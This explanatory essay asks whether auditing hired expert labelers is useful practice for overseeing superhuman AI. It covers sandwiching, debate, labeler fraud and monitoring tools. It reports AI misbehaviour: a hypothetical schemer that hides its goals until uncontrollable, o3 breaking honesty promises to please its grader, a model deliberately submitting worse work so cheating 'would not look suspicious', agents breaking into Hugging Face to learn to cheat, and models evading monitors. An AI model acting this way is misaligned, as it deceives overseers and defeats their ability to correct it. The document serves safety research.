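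A harder version followed in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and they evidently could still find some.

The blind comparisons also rely on experts being able to judge. If the law professors had been unable to tell good answers from bad, the AI would have won about half the time, not 75%. The lopsided result therefore suggests that the model has passed the production threshold and that the experts can still recognize good work. They may instead have been responding to something else, such as polish, but the errors that people found make this less likely to be the whole explanation. According to Boing Boing's *AI beat law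 professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, the professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. King and Worthington found that AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Even so, the experts' judgments were noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders spent over an hour on the average comparison, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. If their errors were independent and there were no ties, each would pick the better work about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71). A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, however much better it was. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because large differences are easier to see. But models will keep improving for some time after comparisons like these can no longer detect it.

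Tests of judgment have a worse problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. People may still be ahead on this task, but a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points whenever it disagreed with them. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had been able to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, unlike the models. A reply confirmed that the researchers had agreed no more often than chance before doing so, which means they had almost no shared standard for a model to surpass until they had discussed their scores.

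There is no clear evidence that experts in any of these professions have passed the recognition threshold in general, though they sometimes have on individual questions. Zhai and colleagues' specialists and models couldn't settle 689 of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Those questions come close to the verification threshold, though a different specialist might still resolve many of them.

### Checks that outlast the experts

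The objection hardly matters for a computer-checked proof, like Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The software would apply the same rules to a proof that no living mathematician could have found or followed, and checking a longer proof takes more computing time but no more mathematical talent.

TasteVal is similar in that a program scores each result on test data the model hasn't seen. Jaffe and Sherburn could therefore show that a model beat the experts without asking any expert to judge its work. On four of the tasks, they also tried withholding the scoring method, as would be normal in real research, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison is biased against the model because the humans had used the scoring method. But the drop fits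 the general pattern that models have improved fastest where success is easy to measure.

Models surpass experts first on tasks that software can check, where nobody needs an expert audit. They take longer to surpass experts on fuzzy tasks, but once they do, there may be no substitute for the experts' judgment. The objection is therefore most serious for fuzzy tasks, which are the ones developers now hire experts to label.

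### Whether the work is drying up

If models were running out of things to learn from experts, contractors should be among the first to notice. Some describe work that suddenly disappears. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a writer who lost her job to ChatGPT and joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

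The supervisor did not say that the model had learned the task, and Mercor offered Katya another project within days. The client might instead have had enough data, disliked what it received or changed its plans. Bianet describes highly qualified workers as expendable in the same article that reports rates of $150 an hour and more, so insecure work and strong demand can evidently coexist.

Total spending shows no sign of collapsing. In August, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Investors doubled their valuation of the company in the year to November, which suggests they did not expect its clients to stop buying soon.

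But the work experts are paid to do seems to be changing. Barton writes that some test tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, because easier tasks no longer make the models fail. An accountant who could once catch a model's mistakes alone may now need a team. Revenue could keep rising even as nobody wanted the work individual contractors used to do.

Spending isn't a reliable sign of any of the three thresholds either. A developer might stop buying labels because a model grades more cheaply, even though experts can still judge well. It might also keep buying labels after they stop being informative, because it would have trouble telling that they had.

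### Slightly past the best people

Cotra answered that nothing special happens at the top of the human range. Suppose a method lets medical students supervise a model as well as junior doctors would, and junior doctors supervise it as well as specialists would. The method never draws on the better group's knowledge, so it should work equally well whether or not a better group exists.

The size of the knowledge gap also gives her argument some support. A researcher with no medical training is much further behind a cardiologist than the best cardiologist would be behind the first model to surpass him. If a method works across the larger gap, a leading cardiologist would have some margin for error when using it to oversee that model.

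Engels and colleagues found that oversight worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger, which is a reason to doubt that hiring experts would work for long. They measured differences in ability as gaps in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate worked better at a given gap than mafia (a party game in which players try to identify secret killers), war games, or the hunt for flaws in code.

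Cotra argued that there is no abrupt change at the top of the human range, and Engels and colleagues found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap between overseer and model grows. Both could be right. If success falls steadily with the gap, a method could work on a model just past the best experts and fail on its successors. Engels and colleagues also considered nested oversight, in which people oversee a slightly stronger model, that model oversees a stronger one, and so on. This keeps every gap small, but each added step can fail. If each of five steps has an independent 90% chance of success, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

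Cotra's argument therefore depends on how long models stay only slightly ahead. On TasteVal, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would raise Opus 5.5's multiplier from 2.3 to about 37. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, a gain of about 77% a year. An overseer who judges finished work should probably care more about quality than speed, so she may have more time than the multiplier's growth suggests. Both trends come from only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn put wide margins of error on them.

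### What weaker experts can add

A cardiologist can be useful even if he is no better than the model, as long as he has knowledge that the model or its overseer lacks. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, shows how to turn such knowledge into an estimate of a model's accuracy. Each possible answer falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. The specialist usually rules it out.

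If each question has K options and q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the option that was ruled out, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This is because a model that is wrong on 30% of questions would pick the ruled-out option on a third of those, or 10% of the total. At 70% accuracy, it takes about 386 of these judgments to match the precision of 100 full answers.

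The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. If specialists wrongly rule out the correct option on 5% of four-option questions, a perfect model will avoid the ruled-out option 95% of the time, and its estimated accuracy will be 85%. With ten options, the estimate would be 55%. The method works well for a model that knows cardiology, oncology and neurology when each doctor knows only one of them. But if the model knows more cardiology than the cardiologists do, their errors will make it look much worse than it is. So this approach can put off the verification threshold for broad questions but does little for deep ones.

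People can also help when they are worse on average than the AI, as they were in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Based on the figures, giving people the 15% of sentences the AI rater was least sure about, with no assistance, would have raised overall accuracy from about 88% to about 89%. This modest gain depended on the AI rater being unsure when it was likely to be wrong, so its confident mistakes would have gone through. A better AI rater might leave people with an even smaller share of the sentences, or none.

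In TasteVal, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. A researcher who would do worse than the model overall could still usefully ask whether its latest result was real.

Tools could also keep improving along with the models they check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work which found that larger models gave answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics. When, if ever, a model reaches the verification threshold on fuzzy tasks will depend on whether the critics keep up. It will also matter whether people can trust the critics, which might have their own reasons to mislead them.

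### What the objection rules out

The objection does show that expert labels can't be a permanent source of correct answers. Suppose a model is right about 97% of yes-or-no questions, a panel of experts is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. The model and the panel will disagree on 12.4% of the questions, and the panel will be wrong in 78% of those cases. The model would score 87.6% against the panel's labels, while a model that copied all the panel's answers, including the mistakes, would score 100%, so training on those labels would make the better model worse.

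This trouble starts at the production threshold if the panel writes its answers without seeing the model's. If the panel reads the model's answer and reasoning, it may realize the model is right, and its judgments can stay useful until the recognition threshold. A developer could therefore rely on its experts for longer by asking them to judge answers rather than supply them, though it would need to watch for experts who simply defer to the model.

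Even if hiring experts is a stopgap, auditing them can still be useful practice. When a model overtakes the cardiologist, the researcher will still know less than he does, and he will still make mistakes she can't see. But the developer would no longer have a commercial reason to hire him, so it would have to pay specifically for practice that had been nearly free. That weakens the argument that the lessons are cheap, though the audits could still teach them.

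The cost might be manageable. The human attempts in TasteVal cost an average of $9,123 each, including computing. At that rate, a hundred attempts at similar tasks would cost less than a quarter of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

The more pressing limit is that a developer can score such practice only while some people still know the answers. To learn how quickly a method gets worse as the knowledge gap grows, researchers have to try it at several gaps and have those people grade each result. They can do this now for the stent question, with students, general practitioners and cardiologists as overseers and a senior panel as graders. They couldn't do it for a model whose mistakes the panel can't recognize, so they would have to forecast how the method will perform on such a model from measurements made beforehand.

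## The objection that hired experts cooperate and a model might not

The other main objection to treating expert audits as practice is that hired experts mostly cooperate with their overseers and a model might not. The cardiologist, for example, wants to be paid and would presumably like heart patients to get good advice.

It is less certain than it sounds that hired experts cooperate. A model might fail to cooperate in several ways, and auditing experts is better practice for some of these than for others.

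### Four ways to go wrong

An expert or a model can let an overseer down in at least four ways:

| Kind of failure | How the cardiologist might do it | How a model might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error: trying to give the right answer and failing | He learned his practice before the guidelines changed | It learned an outdated rule from old textbooks |
| Cutting corners: saving effort while appearing to do the work | He reads the first line of the patient's message and guesses | It reports checking a source that it never opened |
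| Pleasing the grader: giving whatever answer will earn approval | He picks answer A because he knows the researcher thinks it looks careful | It recommends A because graders have usually approved of cautious answers |
| Deliberate deception: misleading the overseer to reach a goal of its own | He favors a drug whose maker secretly pays him | It behaves well during testing so that developers will release it, then pursues a goal they never gave it |

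Honest errors and cut corners tend to produce wrong answers on questions the researcher can score, so her ordinary checks have some chance of catching them. But on those questions, someone who wants to please her looks like a conscientious expert, because the way to please her is to answer correctly. So does someone who wants to deceive her, if he knows not to lie where she would notice.

Cotra, who proposed sandwiching, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would, without seeing a résumé or calling a reference. Some applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes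 the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

Asking the applicants to explain their plans and choosing the one that makes the most sense may not protect the child, because a bad plan can make perfect sense to an eight-year-old and a schemer will say whatever gets the job. Hiring the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own may not work either, because an adult who really decided like an eight-year-old would ruin the company, and a schemer could fake the resemblance. A long trial seems more promising, but the child can judge it only by feeling happy and seeing money in the bank, and a schemer would behave perfectly until the job was permanent.

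In this analogy, the child is a person training a powerful model, and the hiring process is the training. Training selects a model that scores well, but several different models might score equally well. Cotra gives the example of a made-up object, a "thneeb". In the training pictures, all thneebs have the same shape and are red. If they then had to choose between an object with that shape in another color and a red object with a different shape, most people would go by shape, while neural networks usually go by color. A network that learned "red" makes no mistakes in training, so training would not correct it. Similarly, wherever graders can tell good answers from bad, a model that learned to seek approval would score as well as one that learned to help people.

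Cotra calls the analogy imperfect, and it makes the problem look as hard as possible. The child can check almost nothing and may get only one chance. The applicants also arrive with their motives already formed, whereas training shapes a model's motives, if it has any. Some of the optimists Cotra describes expect that a model rewarded for honesty where people can check its answers would probably be honest elsewhere too.

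The researcher is much better placed than the child because she can confirm that the cardiologist has a license, ask another cardiologist about him, and stop sending him work at any time.

### Labelers who cheat

Licenses and degrees are useful only if someone checks them. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells a story from the magazine *Inc.*, which obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program in which the labeling company Scale AI promised Google the help of specialists. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. A former manager told *Inc.* that nobody verified whether contributors had the degrees that clients required, and that the company once put 800 spammers on the manager's team. Many spammers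 collected their pay, and some came back after the company caught them.

Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies and said its safeguards removed spam before any work reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true. A reviewer with no training in physics can easily spot gibberish but would probably let through a confident, well-written wrong answer, so the safeguards may have removed the least harmful spam.

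The problem continued after the early rush to hire workers. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The projects' internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and programs that detect AI-written text, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

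In a press article that a forum user, Infrapink, reposted in part, two trainers describe using AI in their work. "Alice" felt no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks and said only the sloppiest users get caught. "Bob" secretly used AI while working for the platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took of workers' desktops at random intervals. He said managers wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban.

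Two anonymous workers can't show how common this is, but if Alice is right, counts of dismissals mostly measure carelessness. Her answers may still be good, since a good chatbot may know more than she does. But the developer has paid for independent human judgment and received a model's opinion, perhaps from the same model it is trying to correct.

Sometimes the work is done by someone other than the person the platform approved. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in labelers' accounts, which are most valuable when the owner lives in a country where the platforms pay well. Its reporters posed as an account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the tasks. Six people in Kenya showed interest. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another said he ran a team that could handle mathematics, physics and chemistry, but that Outlier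 had blocked 40 of his accounts.

These people had good reason to exaggerate. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed it over. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts, and the blocked accounts suggest that its checks catch some of them. But the man working on the Canadian account thought accounts were usually suspended for poor work. If so, people who rent accounts have a strong incentive to do the work well, and a researcher who checked only the quality of her labels might never learn that the labeler listed as a cardiologist was a capable student in another country.

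Platforms also ban honest contractors by mistake. Scale AI left project files open to anyone with the link, and according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the files marked some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned". An audit that treats every odd label as fraud will drive away honest specialists, who are the people most likely to give an answer the auditor didn't expect.

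### Experts whose customers can't judge them

None of these reports includes a rate of cheating. Economists have measured such rates for credence goods, services whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, how much they needed. They usually send in a customer whose real needs they already know, which works like a hidden gold item in a labeling audit.

In a study published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. About 28% of the dentists recommended treatment. Some may have sincerely disagreed about the tooth, but dentists with more open appointments recommended needless treatment more often, which suggests that money influenced some recommendations. The patient sometimes seemed well informed, but this made no significant difference.

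In 2013 Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues reported on 348 taxi rides that undercover passengers took in Athens. Some posed as locals, some as Greeks from out of town and some as foreigners. Drivers took passengers who didn't seem to know the city on longer detours. Passengers who didn't seem to know the local fares were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. So the drivers matched their cheating to what each passenger didn't seem to know.

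In a 2016 study, Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70, but it rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mostly because shops replaced more parts than necessary and charged for more working time.

So it isn't safe to assume that experts cooperate with customers who can't check their work. Still, when they could have exploited a patient, about 72% of the dentists said that no treatment was necessary. Labelers also have less to gain from a particular answer. A dentist earns more by recommending a filling, while the cardiologist earns the same whether he chooses A or B. Unless he has an outside interest, such as payments from a drug company, his main temptation is to finish sooner.

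The taxi experiment also suggests an audit that needs no gold labels. The researcher could tell half of her cardiologists that senior heart specialists will review their labels and the other half that AI researchers will, and arrange the reviews accordingly. If she assigned the same questions to both groups at random, honest and diligent doctors should give much the same answers either way. A consistent difference would mean some of them were working to satisfy the reviewer, though it wouldn't show which group was right.

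### What a cheat stands to lose

A weak check can deter a person who has a lot to lose. Suppose faking an item saves the cardiologist half an hour, worth about $48 at $95 an hour, and the researcher has only a 1% chance of catching him. If getting caught would cost him $20,000 in future work, his expected loss is $200, about four times his gain. A lawsuit or a complaint to his medical board would cost him much more. The same check would do little to deter someone who works on a rented account and can rent another.

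It is hard to say what a model stands to lose. Developers can retrain it or withdraw it, but a schemer might respond to that threat by hiding its aims more carefully. Cotra describes how this could happen to a model that learns to design drugs:

1. Early in training, understanding chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to pursue that understanding for its own sake.
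2. As it learns more about the world, it works out that it is a model in training and that its developers want useful drugs.
3. It also works out that they would change its aims if it openly put science first. It therefore designs good drugs until nobody can control it, and then does what it wanted to do all along.

Nothing in the model's work would look wrong until the end of this story. The story is hypothetical, and Cotra notes that many optimists doubt such models will have long-term goals at all. People can also wait years to betray an employer, as spies do, but someone who rates medical answers for ten hours a week has little reason to behave well for years in order to cheat later. A developer is therefore unlikely to see much of this kind of deception in its labeling projects.

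Labelers also mostly cheat separately, so a project can usually expect one lazy doctor's mistakes to differ from another's. The team with 40 blocked accounts would be an exception, if it existed. Copies of a model share their training, so they can make the same error or have the same aim. They can also work together. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

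Training may matter even more, because it favors the mistakes that reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues warned. In the case of the man with the stent, suppose that graders with no medical training approve 90% of answers like B, which are right, and 95% of answers like A, which are wrong but sound careful, and that each round of training makes an answer more common in proportion to how often graders approve it. The odds of an answer like A then grow by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, each round. A model that gave such answers 1% of the time at first would give them about 69% of the time after 100 rounds.

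Actual training is more complicated, but this is why small, consistent biases in graders' preferences are a concern. A cardiologist has patients, colleagues and a medical education to remind him why B is right, while the model's reward in this example comes only from the graders.

### Measuring whether a model works for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this happens to real models. It defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' goals, so ordinary tests can't measure reward-seeking.

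Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. They picked a harmless choice in programming, such as whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides according to which the grader prefers loops and users prefer single expressions. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
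3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They compared how often each copy wrote loops.

If the model writes more loops when it believes the grader likes them, even though it also believes users don't, it is favoring the grader over users. This test is much like the taxi study, in which researchers changed what drivers believed about their passengers.

Both halves of the belief were necessary, because when the documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. Stating the grader's preference in the task didn't work well either, because a model could recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

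To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. In the most worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise this often:

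| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the 9% is the striking figure. The model kept its word mainly when it believed the grader wanted it to. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average as training went on. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on programming tests had a similar effect. The average shift in its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

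These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the model that OpenAI released behaves, and o3 is now old. The experiments cover only programming. All the documents in the honesty test discussed honesty at length, which may have lowered both rates. The comparison between the versions is more reliable than any single percentage, and it suggests that ordinary training for ability can make a model give more weight to its grader.

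Reward-seeking includes pleasing the grader as an end in itself and pleasing it to protect some other goal, so the measurement can't be used to distinguish Cotra's sycophants from her schemers. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that developers can fix the problem by training on more varied tasks, because a skilled reward-seeker would score just as well on the new tasks and the training would have nothing to correct.

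Some cases look very much like human cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity test. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off the institute's security alarm. AISI regards its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts. The number of contractors who lost their jobs is likewise a lower bound on how many cheated.

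Auditing experts is better practice for dealing with reward-seeking than the objection implies, because a labeler who picks the answer the reviewer will like poses much the same problem as a model that does so. A researcher could practice looking for this behavior in people, by varying who reviews their work, before having to look for it in a model.

### Checks that work only on a model

A model is easier to audit than a cardiologist in several ways. The researcher can ask it about the man with the stent, then change one detail, such as his age, the order of the answers or the supposed identity of the reader, and ask a copy that has no memory of the first conversation. A cardiologist would notice the repetition, remember what he had said and start to wonder why she was asking again.

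An auditor can test a model thousands of times. If it misbehaves in one case out of 1,000, ten tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, while 3,000 tests have a 95% chance. But these odds assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it can recognize a test, more tests of the same kind won't help.

Developers can also inspect part of a model's thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have another model read all of it. Bob, by contrast, had only occasional screenshots of his colleagues' desktops. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect one that developers could easily lose.

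AISI found that by December 2026 many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some of them faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

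AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that, when researchers ask them to, recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. In simulations where researchers told models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, recent models also succeeded more often. These results show what models can do when instructed, not what they choose to do. But written reasoning is becoming easier to fake, which is a problem for an overseer who relies on it.

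Researchers can also look for signs of a model's thinking in its *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns a list of activations into a description in plain English. A second copy predicts the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the predictions as close as possible to the original numbers, so the description has to contain a lot of information about what the model was computing.

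During the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. No one could examine a cardiologist this way. But the training rewards a description only for helping the second copy reconstruct the numbers, not for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, much as the researcher would want a second source before accusing a doctor.

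Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, has found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar monitor at Anthropic, which detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even though neither the task nor the model had mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, so researchers can use a monitor like this to choose which episodes to examine, but not to establish that the model was trying to please the grader in them.

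*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the limits of such tools from inside Anthropic. The company's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to aim for a complete explanation of their mechanisms. This proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

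Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in some of its monitors. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense. AISI likewise concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, and its *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers are therefore losing some access to models' written reasoning before they have a dependable substitute.

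Researchers testing these tools have another advantage in that they can create a dishonest model on purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a model that other researchers had intentionally misaligned. AI agents that could read the model's activations were better at identifying what was wrong with it than agents that couldn't. The nearest equivalent with people is to pay experts to lie, as the debate experiments did, but those experts stop lying when the session ends.

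A model that researchers have made dishonest may still differ from one that became dishonest by itself and has reasons to hide it. Cotra reports that optimists expect many chances to practice on problems like those powerful models will pose, and expect the solutions to carry over. Pessimists expect few chances to practice on deliberate deception, perhaps only a couple of years between the first true schemers and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future. The pessimists' case against expert audits is strong on this point, because a developer could audit cardiologists for a decade without meeting one who had given good answers all that time to win its trust.

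## How much a success or failure with human experts shows

A check's failure with human experts is usually stronger evidence about how it would work on a superhuman model than its success. Suppose a second doctor writes one criticism of each of the cardiologist's labels, the researcher then accepts or rejects the label, and a panel of senior heart specialists later grades her decisions. If she accepted most of the wrong labels, the check would probably fail on a superhuman model too, because the model would know more than the cardiologist and might be less cooperative. For the same reasons, the check could still fail on the model even if she caught most of the wrong labels.

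Irving and Askell thought that when people stand in for AI in an experiment, a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI became more advanced. They worried most that an experiment would make a method look good when it wasn't, perhaps only because the people told to lie were bad at lying.

They also thought that an early failure would leave time to act. Researchers could switch to another method or argue for policies that slow dangerous development. They could also conclude that people can't judge certain kinds of questions, and try to stop models from pretending to answer them.

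Bayes' rule, with illustrative inputs, gives an idea of how large the difference might be. The researcher starts out 30% confident that her check would work on superhuman AI. If it would, it has a 90% chance of passing the test with cardiologists. If it wouldn't, it still has a 60% chance, because cardiologists are easier to oversee.

chance it works, after a pass = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%

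chance it works, after a failure = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.03 / 0.31, or about 10%

A pass multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a failure divides them by 4. But on these numbers she should expect a pass 69% of the time, so her work will most likely make her slightly more hopeful.

Repeating the test might not help much. Five passes would raise her confidence that the check would work on superhuman AI from 30% to 76% if a bad check's passes were independent. They probably aren't, because a check that passes only because cardiologists don't try to deceive her will pass again for the same reason. She would learn more from a harder test. If a bad check had only a 30% chance of passing it, and a good one still had a 90% chance, a single pass would raise her confidence from 30% to 56%.

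### Failures that would not carry over

Some checks fail with people because they take too much time or money. In one of their expert debates, Irving and Askell let the debaters take back moves to produce the best possible transcript. This took many hours, so they didn't allow it in a later debate. Models could take back moves repeatedly with little extra time or money. Developers could also run a full version of Barnes and colleagues' cross-examination with models, since they can copy a model but not a person.

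Other failures reflect how well researchers carried out an idea more than the idea itself. Recchia and colleagues gave some of their freelancers research guidelines written by a language model and found no overall benefit. But experts judged many of the guidelines unhelpful, and the freelancers may have varied in how hard they tried. The result is good evidence against those guidelines but much weaker evidence against guidelines in general. It was also hard for people to improve on the model, because it was already quite accurate.

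If problems like these gave even a good check a 30% chance of failing with people, a failure would lower the researcher's 30% only to about 24%. How much a failure should worry her therefore depends on its cause:

| Why the check failed with the cardiologist | Would it fail on a superhuman model? |
|---|---|
| The researcher believed a fluent but wrong explanation | Probably, since the model could write more convincing ones |
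| The doctors took too long or cost too much | Not for that reason, if models can do the same work cheaply |
| The second doctor was careless or misunderstood the task | Not for that reason, if a capable and honest model takes the second doctor's place |
| The cardiologist was right but couldn't put his reasons into words | Hard to say, since a model might explain itself better or have reasons nobody could follow |

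She can find out some of this by asking the doctors what they were thinking. Their memories may be unreliable, but they have less reason than a scheming model to mislead her about why the check failed.

### Whether rankings carry over

Irving and Askell doubted that an exact score from experiments with people would hold for advanced AI. A form of debate that is 90% reliable on simple tasks might fail on harder ones. They were more hopeful that relative results would hold, such as one form of debate being reliably better than another. Experiments with people would then only need to rule out the worst methods, and researchers could compare the rest on models once the models were good enough.

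Some later work with AI debaters supports the best-known ranking, debate above consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which studied how people's existing beliefs affect their judgments of disputed claims, reports that debate improved accuracy by 6.9% overall while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. But debate beat consultancy in only three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested.

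They also point out that consultancy can look artificially weak if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse, as in many earlier experiments. A labeling project doesn't make its experts argue for answers they think are wrong half the time, so debate may have less of an advantage over an ordinary audit than those experiments suggest.

Rankings can also reverse when the mix of failures changes. Suppose one check catches 90% of honest mistakes and 10% of deliberate deceptions, while another catches 70% of honest mistakes and 50% of deceptions:

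| | First check catches | Second check catches |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labeler, 95% of whose wrong answers are honest mistakes | 86% | 69% |
| Model, half of whose wrong answers are deliberate | 50% | 60% |

These numbers are invented, but a developer in this position would choose the wrong check if it looked only at total errors caught. It should rank checks separately for each kind of failure, though it will find few deliberate deceptions to measure in labeling projects.

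### What centuries of hiring experts have taught

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, John Wentworth called it the most promising part of her plan. He thought any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was "completely and totally doomed", because its results would only have to look good. He said sandwiching at least addressed this problem by bringing in outside experts at the end. But he also saw an 80% chance that researchers would need major conceptual progress to solve it across different subjects. Cotra replied that few people had worked on the problem and nobody yet knew how hard it was.

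Wentworth answered that people had been working on very similar problems for centuries. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. An owner who is also an expert on contracts usually gets a better one. Wentworth had seen the same problem with product designers who couldn't code and with people taking out mortgages. If clients haven't learned how to close this gap after centuries of hiring lawyers, AI developers may not learn how from a few years of hiring cardiologists.

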